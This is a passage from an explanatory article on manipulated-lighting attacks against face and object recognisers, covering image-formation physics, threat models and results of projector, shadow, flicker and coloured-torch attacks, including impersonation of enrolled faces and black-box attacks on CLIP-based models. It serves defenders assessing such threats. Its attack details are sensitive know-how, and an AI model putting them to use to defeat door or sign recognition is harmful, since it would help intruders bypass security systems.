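# Defending face and object recognition against manipulated lighting

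## How lighting changes what a recogniser sees

A recogniser is a model that names the object in an image or decides whether two face images show the same person. Phones, border gates and driver-assistance systems use recognisers, which all depend on the light that reaches a camera. In a lighting attack, someone deliberately changes that light to alter the recogniser's output. Some papers call this a photometric or optical attack. The attacker might cast a shadow, project a pattern, or shine near-infrared light, which people cannot see but many camera sensors can detect. The attacker does not alter the software or the image file.

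Lighting is an obvious target for tampering because recognition has always been sensitive to it. Georghiades, Belhumeur and Kriegman, in *From Few to Many*, start from an observation in earlier face research that changes in lighting and viewing direction almost always alter a face image more than a change of identity does. A program that only compared pixels could therefore rate two strangers under the same lamp as more alike than two photographs of one person under different lamps. Belhumeur and Kriegman (1998), in *What Is the Set of Images of an Object*, printed two photographs of a face with the same expression and viewpoint, but with the light moved by less than 45°. Only a small fraction of the edges (the abrupt changes of brightness on which most recognition methods then relied) appeared in both.

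### From the lamp to the pixel

Light leaves a source and strikes a surface, which absorbs part of it and reflects the rest. A lens gathers some of the reflected light onto a sensor, and each sensor element turns what it collects into a number. The simplest useful model of the reflection concerns a Lambertian surface, an ideal matte surface whose brightness does not depend on where the viewer stands. Soft cloth, concrete and matte paint come close. In the notation of the University of Illinois' *Light and Color*, a lecture on image formation, the model is

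I(x) = ρ(x) S · N(x)

Here I(x) is the image brightness at point x. The albedo, ρ (rho), is the fraction of incoming light that the point reflects. The surface normal, N, is an arrow of length one that points straight out of the surface. S is an arrow from the surface towards the light, and its length represents the light's strength. The dot between N and S is the dot product, which multiplies their lengths by the cosine of the angle between them. A lamp straight in front of a patch therefore has its full effect, a lamp 60° off to the side has half, and a lamp at 90° has none, because a slanting beam spreads over more surface and each point gets less light.

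Many combinations of lighting, orientation and reflectance produce the same brightness, which makes it hard for a recogniser to tell them apart. A patch with albedo 0.8 that faces 60° away from the lamp has brightness 0.4, and so does a patch with albedo 0.4 that faces the lamp directly. Nayar, in *Radiometry and Reflectance*, a Columbia University lecture, calls the problem under-constrained because illumination, orientation and reflectance are all unknown and the camera measures only one intensity. Someone who controls the lighting can therefore give a pale surface the same measured brightness as a dark one.

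The image under several lamps is the sum of the images that each lamp would produce alone. Belhumeur and Kriegman point out that this holds for objects of any shape or material. An attacker's lamp can therefore only add to the light already there, and the attacker has to block a source to darken anything. Because the lamp adds the same amount of light in any room, it matters more in a dim one. Adding 0.1 to a patch with a brightness of 0.1 doubles its brightness, while adding 0.1 to a patch at 0.8 raises it by one eighth.

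Belhumeur and Kriegman describe the extreme case, in which someone with a separate laser for every pixel could produce any image from any object. No attacker has such a setup, but a projector is a step towards it.

### Where the simple model fails

If a patch faces away from the lamp, the dot product is negative, but light intensity cannot be. Georghiades and colleagues therefore replace negative values with zero, which gives I = max(ρ S · N, 0), and call the resulting dark regions attached shadows. A cast shadow appears where one part of an object blocks the light from another, as a nose does to a cheek. Cast shadows are harder to handle because they depend on the whole shape, so the orientation of the cheek alone is not enough to predict them.

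Highlights don't fit the model for a different reason: varnish, wet eyes and oily skin reflect part of the light as a mirror would, so the bright spot moves when the camera moves. Ambient light, the diffuse light from sky and walls, has no single direction S. One can treat it as the sum of many weak lamps, and it fills in the shadows that a single lamp would leave.

Additivity holds in all these cases because it is a property of light, but it stops holding inside the camera. A sensor element has a maximum reading, and anything brighter gets that same reading, which photographers call clipping. If the maximum is 1, patches with brightness 1.2 and 1.8 are both recorded as 1, and software cannot recover the difference. *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis* (2026) describes such saturated pixels as containing energy beyond the sensor's limit. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift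 from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) make the general point that digital processing after capture cannot recover what the camera lost while forming the image.

Overexposure affects images of faces even in fairly careful photography. Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, examined mugshots taken under nominally controlled lighting. Among the photographs of white women whose skin brightness clustered around a single value, 40% had at least a quarter of their skin pixels above 240 out of 255. As that share rises, facial features fade into white.

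### Exposure, white balance and gamma

Shutter time and lens aperture control exposure, the amount of light the sensor collects. The ISO setting then amplifies the signal. Photographers count in stops, where one stop is a factor of two. White balance scales the red, green and blue channels to compensate for the colour of the light. *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) defines it as making neutral surfaces appear neutral. Gamma is a curve that brightens the darker values before storage. *BurstGP* (2026), a method for sharpening bursts of raw photographs, models the curve as raising each value to the power 1/2.2. Doubling the light then multiplies the stored value by only about 1.37, so adding pixel values in an ordinary image file does not correctly simulate an extra lamp. The same model also clips values after white balance, so a colour channel within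 the sensor's range can still lose detail at this step.

Cameras usually choose these settings automatically from the scene, so a lamp aimed at one corner of the frame can alter the rest of the picture too. The settings can have a large effect on recognition accuracy. In a small test, Yuan and colleagues photographed 20 printed pictures at five light levels and ran 12 configurations of object classifiers on the photographs. In their reference set-up, average accuracy was 31% across all the manual exposures, 54% with the camera's automatic exposure, and 79% when they picked, with hindsight, the best exposure for each picture and model.

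Colour errors also lower accuracy, but by less. In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) simulated wrong white balance on the test images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. This lowered the accuracy of six well-known classifiers of the time by between 10 and 11 percentage points.

### From pixels to a decision

An object classifier scores every label on a fixed list, which has 1,000 labels in the usual ImageNet version, and returns the one with the highest score. A change in lighting causes an error if it makes a wrong label score higher than the correct one. Someone who sees only the returned label can't tell how close the scores were before the change.

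Recognisers can be at their most accurate over only a narrow range of exposures. *SNAP* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2025) tested 23 classifiers on photographs of 100 simple scenes of everyday objects, taken under two light levels with more than 700 combinations of camera settings. Accuracy peaked within about two stops of the best exposure and fell outside that range, more in dark pictures than in bright ones. A more worrying result for a defender came from comparing pictures of the same scene that look practically identical because, for example, a longer shutter time offsets a smaller aperture. Even the five best classifiers were inconsistent on nearly 10% of these scenes, without any attempt to fool them.

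A face recogniser cannot use a fixed list of labels, since new people enrol all the time. Its network turns each face image into an embedding, a list of numbers that training has arranged so that images of one person give similar lists. The network that Pangelinan and colleagues used takes an aligned face of 112 by 112 pixels and produces 512 numbers. To compare two embeddings a and b, the system computes their cosine similarity,

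cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. If the score reaches a threshold, the system declares a match. The operator chooses the threshold, and every choice is a compromise: a higher one lets in fewer strangers (false matches) and turns away more rightful users (false non-matches).

A toy example shows how lighting changes the match score. Anna's face has three matte patches: left and right cheeks with albedo 0.5, and a forehead with albedo 0.6. The forehead faces the camera, and each cheek turns about 37° outwards. The "embedding" is just the three brightness values, and the threshold is 0.90. Anna enrolled with a lamp of strength 1 directly in front of her.

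| Light on Anna | Left cheek, forehead, right cheek | Similarity to enrolled image | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front lamp, strength 1 | 0.40, 0.60, 0.40 | 1.00 | match |
| Front lamp, strength ½ | 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.00 | match |
| Lamp 53° to the right, strength 1 | 0.00, 0.36, 0.48 | 0.82 | no match |
| Both of the last two lamps | 0.20, 0.66, 0.68 | 0.94 | match |

Dimming the lamp doesn't change the score, because cosine similarity ignores overall scale. Moving the lamp sideways puts the left cheek in shadow and lowers the score below the threshold. Adding a weak front lamp makes the recogniser identify Anna again. The last row of brightness values is the sum of the two rows above it.

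A real network is far less crude, and its designers train it to disregard much of the effect of lighting, so the table doesn't show how far a real score would drop. Measured effects are smaller. When Pangelinan and colleagues kept only the 1,000 same-person pairs per group that were closest in brightness, the mean similarity score rose by 4.2% for white women and 1.4% for African American women. They selected existing photographs and did not relight anybody, so other differences between the photographs may account for part of the rise. But a shift of a few percent is enough to change the result for a pair whose score is already near the threshold.

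Bad lighting can also cause false matches by hiding the differences between people. Earlier work by members of the same group found more false matches when photographs of two different people were both too dark or both too bright, and more false non-matches when two photographs of one person differed greatly in exposure.

### Bad lighting, lighting attacks and spoofs

Ordinary bad lighting and lighting attacks need separate treatment, though people often confuse them. In ordinary bad lighting, such as a low sun behind someone at a door, nobody chose the light to cause an error, so accuracy averaged over realistic conditions is a fair measure of how well the system copes. An attacker looks for a light that causes the error he wants, and he needs to find it only once. A recogniser that is right under 99% of natural lighting may still fail under the light he picks. The white-balance errors that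 Afifi and Brown simulated belong with ordinary bad lighting because, as they remark, such errors are not an explicit attempt at an attack, even though the resulting failures look much like those of one.

A spoof is a fake shown to the camera as if it were real, such as a printed face or a road sign projected on a wall. The term in biometrics standards is "presentation attack". The recogniser may be working perfectly when a spoof succeeds. A good photograph of Anna looks like Anna, so a high similarity score is correct. Detecting that Anna is absent is the job of a liveness check. Spoofing and manipulated lighting overlap when someone lights a printed photograph so that it passes for a live face. A defence that makes the recogniser less sensitive to lighting does nothing to stop a spoof, and might even help a badly lit photograph to match.

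An attacker may want a face recogniser to fail to recognise him (dodging) or to accept him as a particular other person (impersonation). The side lamp in the table causes dodging, because the system fails to recognise Anna. Suppose that Beth has also enrolled under the front lamp, and that her three albedos are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 (an unlikely face, chosen to simplify the arithmetic). Anna's score against Beth is 0.87 under the front lamp, too low for a match, but it rises to 0.99 under the side lamp, and the system accepts her as Beth. Impersonation is usually harder than dodging because the attacker has to reach one particular embedding, while any sufficiently large change is enough for dodging.

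Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard terms "white-box" and "black-box". A white-box attacker can inspect the model, including its internal parameters, and compute which change to the input would move the score fastest. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, and in practice often develops the attack on their own model and hopes it transfers to the target.

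In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and optimises against the whole defended system. An attack can be white-box without being adaptive. Suppose a defender adds a step that evens out brightness before recognition. This step may ruin a lighting pattern tuned against the recogniser alone, even if the attacker had full access to the recogniser's parameters. But that is little evidence that the step would stop an attacker who accounted for it from the start.

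The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wanted, so 12 successes in 20 attempts is 60%. A reported rate needs to be compared with the error rate without an attack, because if a system turns away 10% of rightful users under plain room light, a "dodging attack" that does nothing also scores 10%. A 20% chance of success per attempt becomes an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent and the system does not lock the attacker out. Some of the studies that Wang and colleagues surveyed report changes in cosine similarity, which count as a success only if the score crosses the system's threshold. With a threshold of 0.40, the system still accepts the match after a fall from 0.80 to 0.55.

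## Deciding which light an attacker could control

An attack success rate is measured with one light source, a few objects and one room. Before using it, a defender has to decide whether an attacker could use the same light on the defender's camera. The defender records the answer in a threat model, a short statement of what the attacker wants, can reach and knows. A defence needs one because no recogniser could withstand an attacker who separately controlled the light reaching every pixel.

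### Five questions for each light source

The assessment starts with access, because a lamp needs a clear line to the object and somebody has to carry it there, power it and aim it. Several attacks also need a rehearsal, in which the attacker projects test patterns onto the same object they mean to attack and photographs it. These earlier visits may be the defender's best chance of catching the attacker, and a defender who thinks only about the moment of the attack will overlook them.

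The lamp's distance and the ambient light together determine how much the added light changes the camera's image. A lamp's total output is measured in lumens, and the light landing on each square metre is measured in lux. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, projected patterns onto a metal stop sign with a 3,600-lumen projector. If the projected pattern covers one square metre, the sign receives at most 3,600 lux. From twice the distance, the same lens spreads the pattern over four square metres, which leaves at most 900 lux. An office has roughly 500 lux and direct midday sun roughly 100,000. At the nearer distance, the projector therefore adds up to about seven times as much light as the office lighting provides, but less than 4% of what full sun does. A narrower beam puts more light on the sign but needs steadier aim.

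An attacker's knowledge of the model can range from full white-box access to a guess. Keeping the model secret offers only limited protection, because attacks developed on an open-source network can also work on a closed one, though usually with a lower success rate. Attackers can also learn by trying, and they learn more per attempt from a system that displays its match score than from a door that just stays shut.

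The visibility of an attack depends on who is looking. A pedestrian may notice a projector's beam but ignore an odd shadow, a guard watching a video feed sees what the camera records, and an unattended gate has no bystanders. Most researchers measure visibility by comparing photographs rather than by asking people whether they noticed anything.

For the camera at a staff entrance, the description of the attacker might read like this. An outsider wants the door to accept him as a particular employee, whose photograph he found on the web. He can bring anything that fits in a bag and stand in the porch for half a minute after dark, when the porch lamp gives 50 lux. He can't touch the camera or the lamp. He doesn't know which recogniser the door uses, but he can rehearse at home against open-source ones. A guard can see the porch on a screen. A tester can reproduce all of these conditions, and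 some are already enough to show that a small projector is a serious threat, because the porch is lit at only 50 lux.

### How a projector attack works

Gnanasambandam and colleagues call their attack OPAD. It builds on an ordinary digital attack, in which a white-box attacker alters the pixels of an image file to raise the score of a wrong label. The obvious next step is to project the pattern of changes onto the real object. That tends to fail, because the camera receives a different pattern from the one the computer worked out. A projector doesn't brighten in proportion to the numbers sent to it. The surface reflects some colours better than others, and differently from point to point. The room adds light of its own. For a point x, OPAD's model of all this is

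g(x) = V(x) M(f(x)) + b(x)

Here f(x) holds the red, green and blue values sent to the projector, and M is the projector's response curve. V(x) is a three-by-three matrix that gives how much of each projected colour reaches each of the camera's colour channels. The term b(x) is the background light, and g(x) is what the camera records.

An example with one grey channel and invented numbers shows the problem. Let M(f) = f², V = 0.5 and b = 0.2, and let the projector start at an even grey of 0.5. The camera then reads 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.325. Suppose the digital attack requires the camera's reading at this point to increase by 0.1. Raising the projector's value by 0.1 gives 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.2 = 0.38, an increase of only 0.055. To get the full 0.1, the attacker has to raise the projector's value from 0.5 to about 0.67.

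The even grey light lets the attacker darken a point as well as brighten it, because he can take some of that light away. In the example, he can move the camera's reading anywhere from 0.2 (projector value 0) to 0.7 (projector value 1), a change of −0.125 to +0.375.

OPAD puts this model inside the search for a pattern. With T as shorthand for the whole path from projector to photograph, f₀ for the even grey and δ for the pattern added to it, the attacker solves

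maximise L(T(f₀ + δ), target) subject to ‖T(f₀ + δ) − T(f₀)‖ < α and 0 ≤ f₀ + δ ≤ 1

L measures how strongly the classifier favours the target label. The limit α keeps the photograph close to the one under plain grey light, and the last condition keeps the projector within its range. Each pass of the search takes one step of a standard digital attack on the photograph, then works backwards through T to find the projector values that step would require. It clips those values to between 0 and 1, runs them forwards through T to predict what the camera would record, and starts the next step from there. The attacker needs six photographs of the scene under known patterns to estimate T, then computes the attack and projects it once, with no trial and error at the scene.

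The model also limits Ω (omega), the set of all changes that the projector can produce in the photograph. On a dark surface with V = 0.05, the range in the example shrinks to between −0.0125 and +0.0375. Bright surroundings also shrink the range. If the background light becomes ten times brighter and the camera shortens its exposure to keep the reading at 0.325, the range becomes −0.019 to +0.057.

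Gnanasambandam and colleagues work out the consequence for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the results and decides by the sign of the total. If the total is positive for the correct label, the attacker has to bring it below zero to change the decision. The attacker lowers it most by setting each pixel to one end of its available range, the top where the weight is negative and the bottom where it is positive. If these changes together lower the total by less than its original value, no pattern from that projector can change the decision.

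Deep networks aren't linear, so this calculation doesn't apply to them, and the paper's claim to know exactly which objects an attacker can attack is too strong. But Ω depends only on the projector, the surface and the room, so a defender can measure it on site and search for dangerous patterns only among those a projector could produce there.

In the main experiment, the team made 16 targeted attacks on each of four objects, using two classifiers to which they had full access, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They succeeded in 31 of 64 attempts: all 16 with a cardigan, 8 with a basketball, 4 with a mug and 3 with a teddy bear. Success varied much less between the two classifiers (17 of 32 against 14 of 32), which supports the team's view that the optics mattered more than the network. A defender who tests only on a shiny mug will therefore greatly overestimate how well the system resists these attacks.

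A test of whether the compensation was worthwhile used a book and 15 randomly chosen target labels. OPAD succeeded with 10 of the labels. The simpler method in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Arora and colleagues, 2020), which applies one colour correction to the whole scene, succeeded with 3.

The attack on the stop sign still worked when the camera shifted by 30° but failed when the camera zoomed far out. The team computed the pattern for a sensor setting of ISO 800, and it also worked at 200, 400 and 1,600. It failed at 3,200, where many pixels had reached the sensor's maximum. The paper suggests two defences based on such failures but tests neither. One is to light an object so that its key features nearly saturate the sensor. This looks risky, because saturation also destroys detail that the recogniser needs. The other is to keep projecting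 known patterns onto the object, which would at least spoil the attacker's measurements.

OPAD is visible, and its team say they can't make it unnoticeable, because a change too small for the eye to see is often lost between projector, surface and camera. *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless lists it among the imperceptible attacks, so the "stealthy" labels in this literature need checking against the original photographs.

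### From one viewpoint to many

OPAD is now dated, as is SLAP (short-lived adversarial perturbations), another projector attack from 2021, by Lovisotto and colleagues. Projection appeals to an attacker because the pattern disappears when he switches off the projector, whereas a sticker on a sign stays behind as evidence. Fang and colleagues class SLAP's pattern as visible. Later work has mostly tried to make the patterns fainter and to make them work against more than one classifier and from more than one camera position.

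In 2022 Huang and Ling replaced OPAD's explicit formula with a neural network that learns from examples how a projected pattern will look in the photograph. Their attack, SPAA, needs a fixed camera and a separate pattern for each classifier. *CAPAA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the learned model but searches for one pattern to fool three classifiers at once (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and Inception v3). It also concentrates the pattern on the parts of the object that the classifiers rely on most, so that less of it falls on background that might leave the frame when the camera moves.

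CAPAA and SPAA were tested on ten objects from seven camera poses: the original, turns of 15° and 30° to either side, and two changes of focal length. With three classifiers, that makes 210 decisions at each of four limits on how visible the pattern could be. On average, CAPAA produced a wrong label in 82.02% of cases and SPAA in 64.68%. A version of CAPAA that did not concentrate on important regions also reached 82.02%, so concentrating on them made the pattern fainter but not more successful.

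CAPAA's advantage over SPAA almost vanished on classifiers that the attack had not trained against. On four such networks, CAPAA succeeded in 29% to 58% of cases and SPAA in 27% to 55%. In a separate test with a teddy bear and four classifiers, moving the camera still lowered the success rate, from 93.75% at the original pose to 48.75% across several poses. Li and colleagues say that CAPAA depends on the pose because it computes its pattern from only one position.

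Targeted attacks were harder throughout. A pattern meant to make the system classify the teddy bear as a rooster might produce "hen" instead. This counts as a failed targeted attack, but the system has still misclassified the teddy bear.

Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, accounted for changes in camera position. They photographed each scene from 18 viewpoints under several projected patterns and built a three-dimensional model of it from many small, flat patches, each with its own position, orientation, colour and roughness. Their search for a pattern renders the scene from all 18 viewpoints at every step and averages the results, so a pattern that works from only one side scores badly.

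The test covered 900 decisions, from five scenes, 20 new viewpoints for each, three classifiers and three settings of the visibility limit. VIPA produced a wrong label in 74.89% of them and the intended wrong label in 32.00%. The corresponding rates for CAPAA were 56.89% and 18.78%. CAPAA's fall from its earlier 82% shows how little such figures carry over from one set of objects, viewpoints and networks to another. VIPA's success rate also varied, rising to 90.93% on three further scenes with nothing else changed. When Han and colleagues computed the pattern from one viewpoint instead of 18, VIPA's rate fell to 50.74%.

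The attack may not have caused some of these successes. Han and colleagues defined the correct label as the one a classifier gave most often across the viewpoints under plain grey light, and they note that a clock can be a "wall clock" from one angle and an "analog clock" from another. Their formula counts any other label as a success, even at viewpoints where the classifier would have given a different label without the attack. This objection applies much less to the targeted figure of 32%, because a classifier is unlikely to give the attacker's chosen label without the attack.

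VIPA and CAPAA both report faint patterns. On a standard scale of colour difference, where about 1 is the smallest step people notice side by side, VIPA's average is just under 1.6 and CAPAA's is between 2.1 and 3.8. But these figures compare the object under the pattern with the object under even grey projector light. Somebody standing nearby would compare the patterned object with how it looked before the projector came on, and would also see the beam.

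For a threat model, the conditions an attack needs matter more than the percentages. In the one scene for which Han and colleagues list the camera positions, the cameras stood between 0.63 and 0.75 metres from the object. Building the model took about 15 minutes, and computing the pattern took another 30 to 45. The object had to stay still throughout, because even a slight movement could mean starting again. The attack struggled with dark surfaces, such as the black parts of a basketball, and with a leafy potted plant, whose leaves hide one another. None of the methods could get the teddy bear classified as sunscreen. A fixed sign or a shop-window display fits these conditions, but a car on the road does not. SPAA, CAPAA and VIPA share an author, Bingyao Huang, so the evidence of steady improvement across them also comes from one research group's measurements.

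### Projected light on faces

An attacker can rehearse projecting light onto his own face for as long as he likes and hold still during the attack, which should reduce the difficulty of projecting onto a moving target. Nguyen and colleagues tested this kind of attack with 50 volunteers in a room with fixed lighting. The attacker needs a photograph of himself, a photograph of the person he wants to impersonate, a projector that can reach his face, and some knowledge of the lighting at the place he plans to attack.

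The method computes a pattern that brings the embedding of the attacker's lit face close to the target's. To cope with head movements, it blends shifted, turned and resized copies of the attacker's photograph into an average face, then looks for a pattern that works on both the original photograph and the average. This is less thorough than testing every copy separately but fast enough to use on the spot. The colour correction assumes that the camera's response to two lights together equals the sum of its responses to each. Gamma and clipping break that assumption, which may be one reason the method did so badly on the book.

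On faces it did well. The team set the match threshold at a level where strangers pass in 0.01% of comparisons.

| Task | FaceNet (open-source) | SphereFace (open-source) | Commercial system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonate one fixed celebrity | 23 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Impersonate one of three celebrities | 14 of 15 | 12 of 15 | not tested |
| Impersonate one of the five most similar people in a database | 44 of 50 | 39 of 50 | not tested |
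| Dodging | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The commercial column deserves the most attention because the team had no access to that system's internals and reused patterns computed on FaceNet. The attack succeeded in 15 of 25 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from about 39% to 79%. Even 39% is alarming for a system that controls a door.

The scoring favoured the attacker, because each attempt lasted about 30 seconds and a single frame above the threshold made it a success. At ten frames a second that is 300 chances, so strangers with no projector could succeed in up to 3% of attempts, and probably more often when the target already looks like them. Chance matches can't explain 23 successes out of 25, but an attacker would succeed less often against a system that takes one photograph per attempt. More frames make a dodger's task harder, because he has to stay unrecognised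 in every one.

Projection attacks failed when the pattern covered so much of the face that the software no longer detected a face, when strong room light made the projection too faint, when the head turned too far, or when the projector was out of focus. Lighting only the cheeks or forehead worked better than covering the whole face.

The results also come from older recognisers, FaceNet from 2015 and SphereFace from 2017. Wang and colleagues distinguish laboratory tests, in which researchers feed photographs to a recogniser, from tests on a finished product such as a phone's face unlock. This study was a laboratory test. It shows that the attack is possible, but we can't infer from 25 attempts in 2020 how often it would work on a current phone or gate with a liveness check in front of the recogniser. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that liveness checks built to catch photographs and masks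 would miss projected light, but they didn't test this.

The most obvious weakness of the method is that people can see a pattern on someone's face. VLA, a visible-light attack that Shen and colleagues published in 2019, gets around this by alternating two pictures on the face, one that carries the pattern and one that hides it. Fang and colleagues explain that when the pictures change more than about 25 times a second, a person sees only a blend of the two, while a camera can catch the pattern by itself. The face then looks badly distorted in the camera's image, so a guard watching a monitor might notice the attack even though a guard at the door would not.

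VLA works only if the camera's exposure is shorter than the cycle. If each picture lasts 1/50 of a second, an exposure of 1/200 of a second can fall entirely within the picture that carries the pattern, but an exposure of 1/25 takes in both pictures and blends them as the eye does. Bright light helps the attack because cameras then use short exposures, but it also weakens the projection, so the attacker has to find a level in between.

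### Shadows, patches of sun and coloured torches

Projector attacks need relative darkness, whereas casting a shadow takes strong light from one direction and no electricity. If direct sun contributes 0.8 of the light on a road sign and the blue sky 0.2, an attacker who blocks the sun from part of the sign reduces that part to a fifth of its brightness, which no projector could do. If thin cloud changes those contributions to perhaps 0.2 from the sun and 0.4 from the sky, the same obstacle leaves two thirds of the light. Under a thick overcast, it casts hardly any shadow.

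The sun is about half a degree wide, so the edge of a shadow blurs by roughly 9 millimetres for every metre between the obstacle and the sign. An attacker who needs a precisely shaped shadow therefore has to place the obstacle close to the sign, and the shadow still drifts across the sign as the sun moves.

In *Shadows Can Be Dangerous* (2022), Zhong and colleagues used shadows to attack traffic-sign recognisers. Fang and colleagues think the attack is strong because people have learned to disregard shadows, so a passer-by can see the shadow plainly and find nothing worth reporting. Hsiao and colleagues (2024) attacked traffic-sign recognition with patches of natural light, like those the sun might produce by chance when it shines through a gap or reflects off a window. For a defender, such attacks are hard to separate from ordinary bad lighting. A shadow that makes a recogniser misread a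 sign may well also occur naturally, so testing for it is worthwhile even where nobody expects an attacker.

Both attacks came from work on older convolutional networks trained to read signs, and newer recognisers have resisted them better. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) reran them digitally on four versions of CLIP. CLIP, a vision-language model, turns pictures and phrases into comparable lists of numbers and labels a picture with the phrase that fits it best. On 300 everyday photographs with 80 possible labels, the shadow attack lowered accuracy by 3 to 16 percentage points and the natural-light attack by at most 3. These results are reassuring about CLIP, but they don't show that sign readers are safe, because a sign usually fills the picture given to a sign reader, and one shadow can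 cover a good part of it.

Zhao and colleagues then introduced an attack of their own, which did far more damage. It places one coloured triangle of light in the scene and describes it with nine numbers: two for position, one for size, three for colour and three for the angles that fix the corners. The search needs no view of the model's interior. It begins with 50 random triangles, keeps those that do most harm, mixes and slightly alters them, and repeats this for up to 200 rounds. "Harm" is a combined score,

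log(p + ε) − H

where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and ε is a tiny constant that avoids taking the logarithm of zero. H is the entropy of the model's answer, a measure that grows as the model spreads its probability over more labels. A low score means that the model has abandoned the correct label and can't settle on another. The attacker does need the probabilities for all the labels, and up to 10,000 queries per picture. A defender can refuse both, although an attacker who guesses which public model lies underneath can run the queries at home.

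On the digital photographs, the triangle, which can cover at most about 5% of a square picture, cut the accuracy of the four CLIP versions from between 93% and 98% to between 11% and 36%. The same altered pictures also misled larger models that write captions or answer questions. With GPT-4 as the judge, LLaVA-1.5 fell from 68% correct answers to 24%, and one version of BLIP-2 fell from 63% to 6%. The attackers had optimised against image encoders of the kind inside these larger models, not against the models themselves. Many products share a few public encoders, so an attacker may already know a good part of a "closed" system. An earlier attack from 2025 that relights the whole photograph by computer did less harm than the triangle on every one of these models.

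The program creates the digital triangle by laying a half-transparent coloured shape over the photograph. A dark colour can therefore darken the object, which light from a torch cannot do. For the physical tests, Zhao and colleagues therefore restricted the search to colours they had measured through the camera, and shone the triangle onto household objects with a torch. They filmed five- to seven-second clips with a phone on a tripod and calculated the share of frames that the model mislabelled.

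The attack can work on real objects, since one model mistook a backpack for a vase and another mistook a computer mouse for a remote control. It is unclear how often it works, because Zhao and colleagues give success rates for individual clips but not the number of objects or attempts, and they selected the frames with wrong captions and answers as illustrations. OpenAI's CLIP was the weakest of the four models in the digital test, with 11% accuracy left, but it was among the more resistant to the real torch, and its attention stayed on the object. A ranking of models by digital attacks can therefore reverse under a real torch. All the models in the study are at least two years old, so its figures are weak evidence about the vision-language systems now in use.

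### The light sources compared

The table applies the five questions to the light sources above. A defender crosses out the rows that the site rules out and records why, because the reasons can stop applying. For example, an attack ruled out because the site is too bright may become possible at night. Strong, diffuse light weakens both projector and shadow attacks, but a floodlight that washes out a projection also gives an attacker a strong directional source for casting shadows. The same questions apply to infrared lamps, lasers and flickering LEDs, but the answers depend mainly on the camera.

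| Light source | Access | Distance | Ambient light | Knowledge of the model | What a bystander sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projector aimed at an object | Clear line to a motionless object, and time beforehand to photograph it under test patterns | Brightness falls with the square of the distance; the cameras in the VIPA scene with listed positions stood under 1 m away | Dim enough for the projector to compete | White-box access to the model or similar ones; success drops on unfamiliar networks | An object in projector light, with a faint to obvious texture |
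| Projector aimed at the attacker's own face | A place in front of the camera, and a photograph of the target for impersonation | Near enough for a sharp, well-aligned pattern | Moderate; strong room light defeats it | An open-source model can stand in for a commercial one | Coloured light on the face |
| Alternating pictures on the attacker's face | As above, with a light source that switches quickly | As above | Bright enough for a short exposure, dim enough for the light to register | A model on which to compute the pattern | Almost plain light; the camera's image looks distorted |
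| Shadow | A position between the sun or a lamp and the object | The edge blurs by about 9 mm per metre in sunlight | Strong light from one direction, little diffuse light | Enough to choose a harmful shape, or luck | An ordinary shadow |
| Patch of natural light | Control of a gap or reflecting surface, or a wait for a chance patch | Depends on the sun and the surroundings | Direct sun, with the object partly in shade | Enough to choose a harmful place, or luck | An ordinary patch of sun |
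| Torch with a coloured shape | Clear line to the object | Short, since the beam spreads and fades | Dim | Probabilities for all labels over up to 10,000 queries, or a similar public model | A small coloured triangle |

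## Establishing what can stay constant when the light changes

Once a defender knows which light an attacker could control, the most attractive defence is to make the recogniser ignore that light. The recogniser would base its decision only on an illumination invariant, a quantity computed from the image that stays the same under any lighting. The invariant must also differ between objects, because a program that outputs 7 for every image is invariant but can't tell one object from another.

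### No single photograph is enough

*In Search of Illumination Invariants* (Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, 2000) examines whether illumination invariants exist. It defines a function of an image as invariant if its value for any given object is the same under every permitted light, and as nondiscriminative if its value is the same for every image of every object.

What can stay constant depends on which lights and objects are allowed. Chen and colleagues remark that a movie projector can create arbitrary images on any object that reflects light, so no invariant can withstand an unrestricted projector. (This requires a dark room, because a projector can only add light.) Their more surprising result is that even against a much weaker attacker, with one distant lamp and a matte object to shine it on, every illumination invariant is nondiscriminative, meaning that it cannot tell objects apart.

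The proof shows that for any two images, whatever they depict, some matte surface would produce one of them under one lamp and the other under another lamp. An example with three pixels in a row makes this concrete. Image I has brightness 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, and its lamp shines from the right, S₁ = (1, 0, 0). Image J has brightness 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and its lamp is at the camera, S₂ = (0, 0, 1). Let f be the height of the surface towards the camera, and let f_x and f_y be its slopes across and up the picture. The arrow n = (−f_x, −f_y, 1) then points straight out of the surface, and dividing it by its length |n| gives the unit normal N. The model I = ρ S · N becomes

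I = −ρ f_x / |n| and J = ρ / |n|

Dividing one equation by the other removes the albedo and leaves f_x = −I/J. Either equation then gives the albedo. If the surface doesn't slope in the other direction (f_y = 0), the results are as follows.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (lamp from the right) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| J (lamp at the camera) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Slope, −I/J | −0.5 | −2 | −1 |
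| Length of n, √(1 + f_x²) | 1.118 | 2.236 | 1.414 |
| Albedo, J × length | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.141 |

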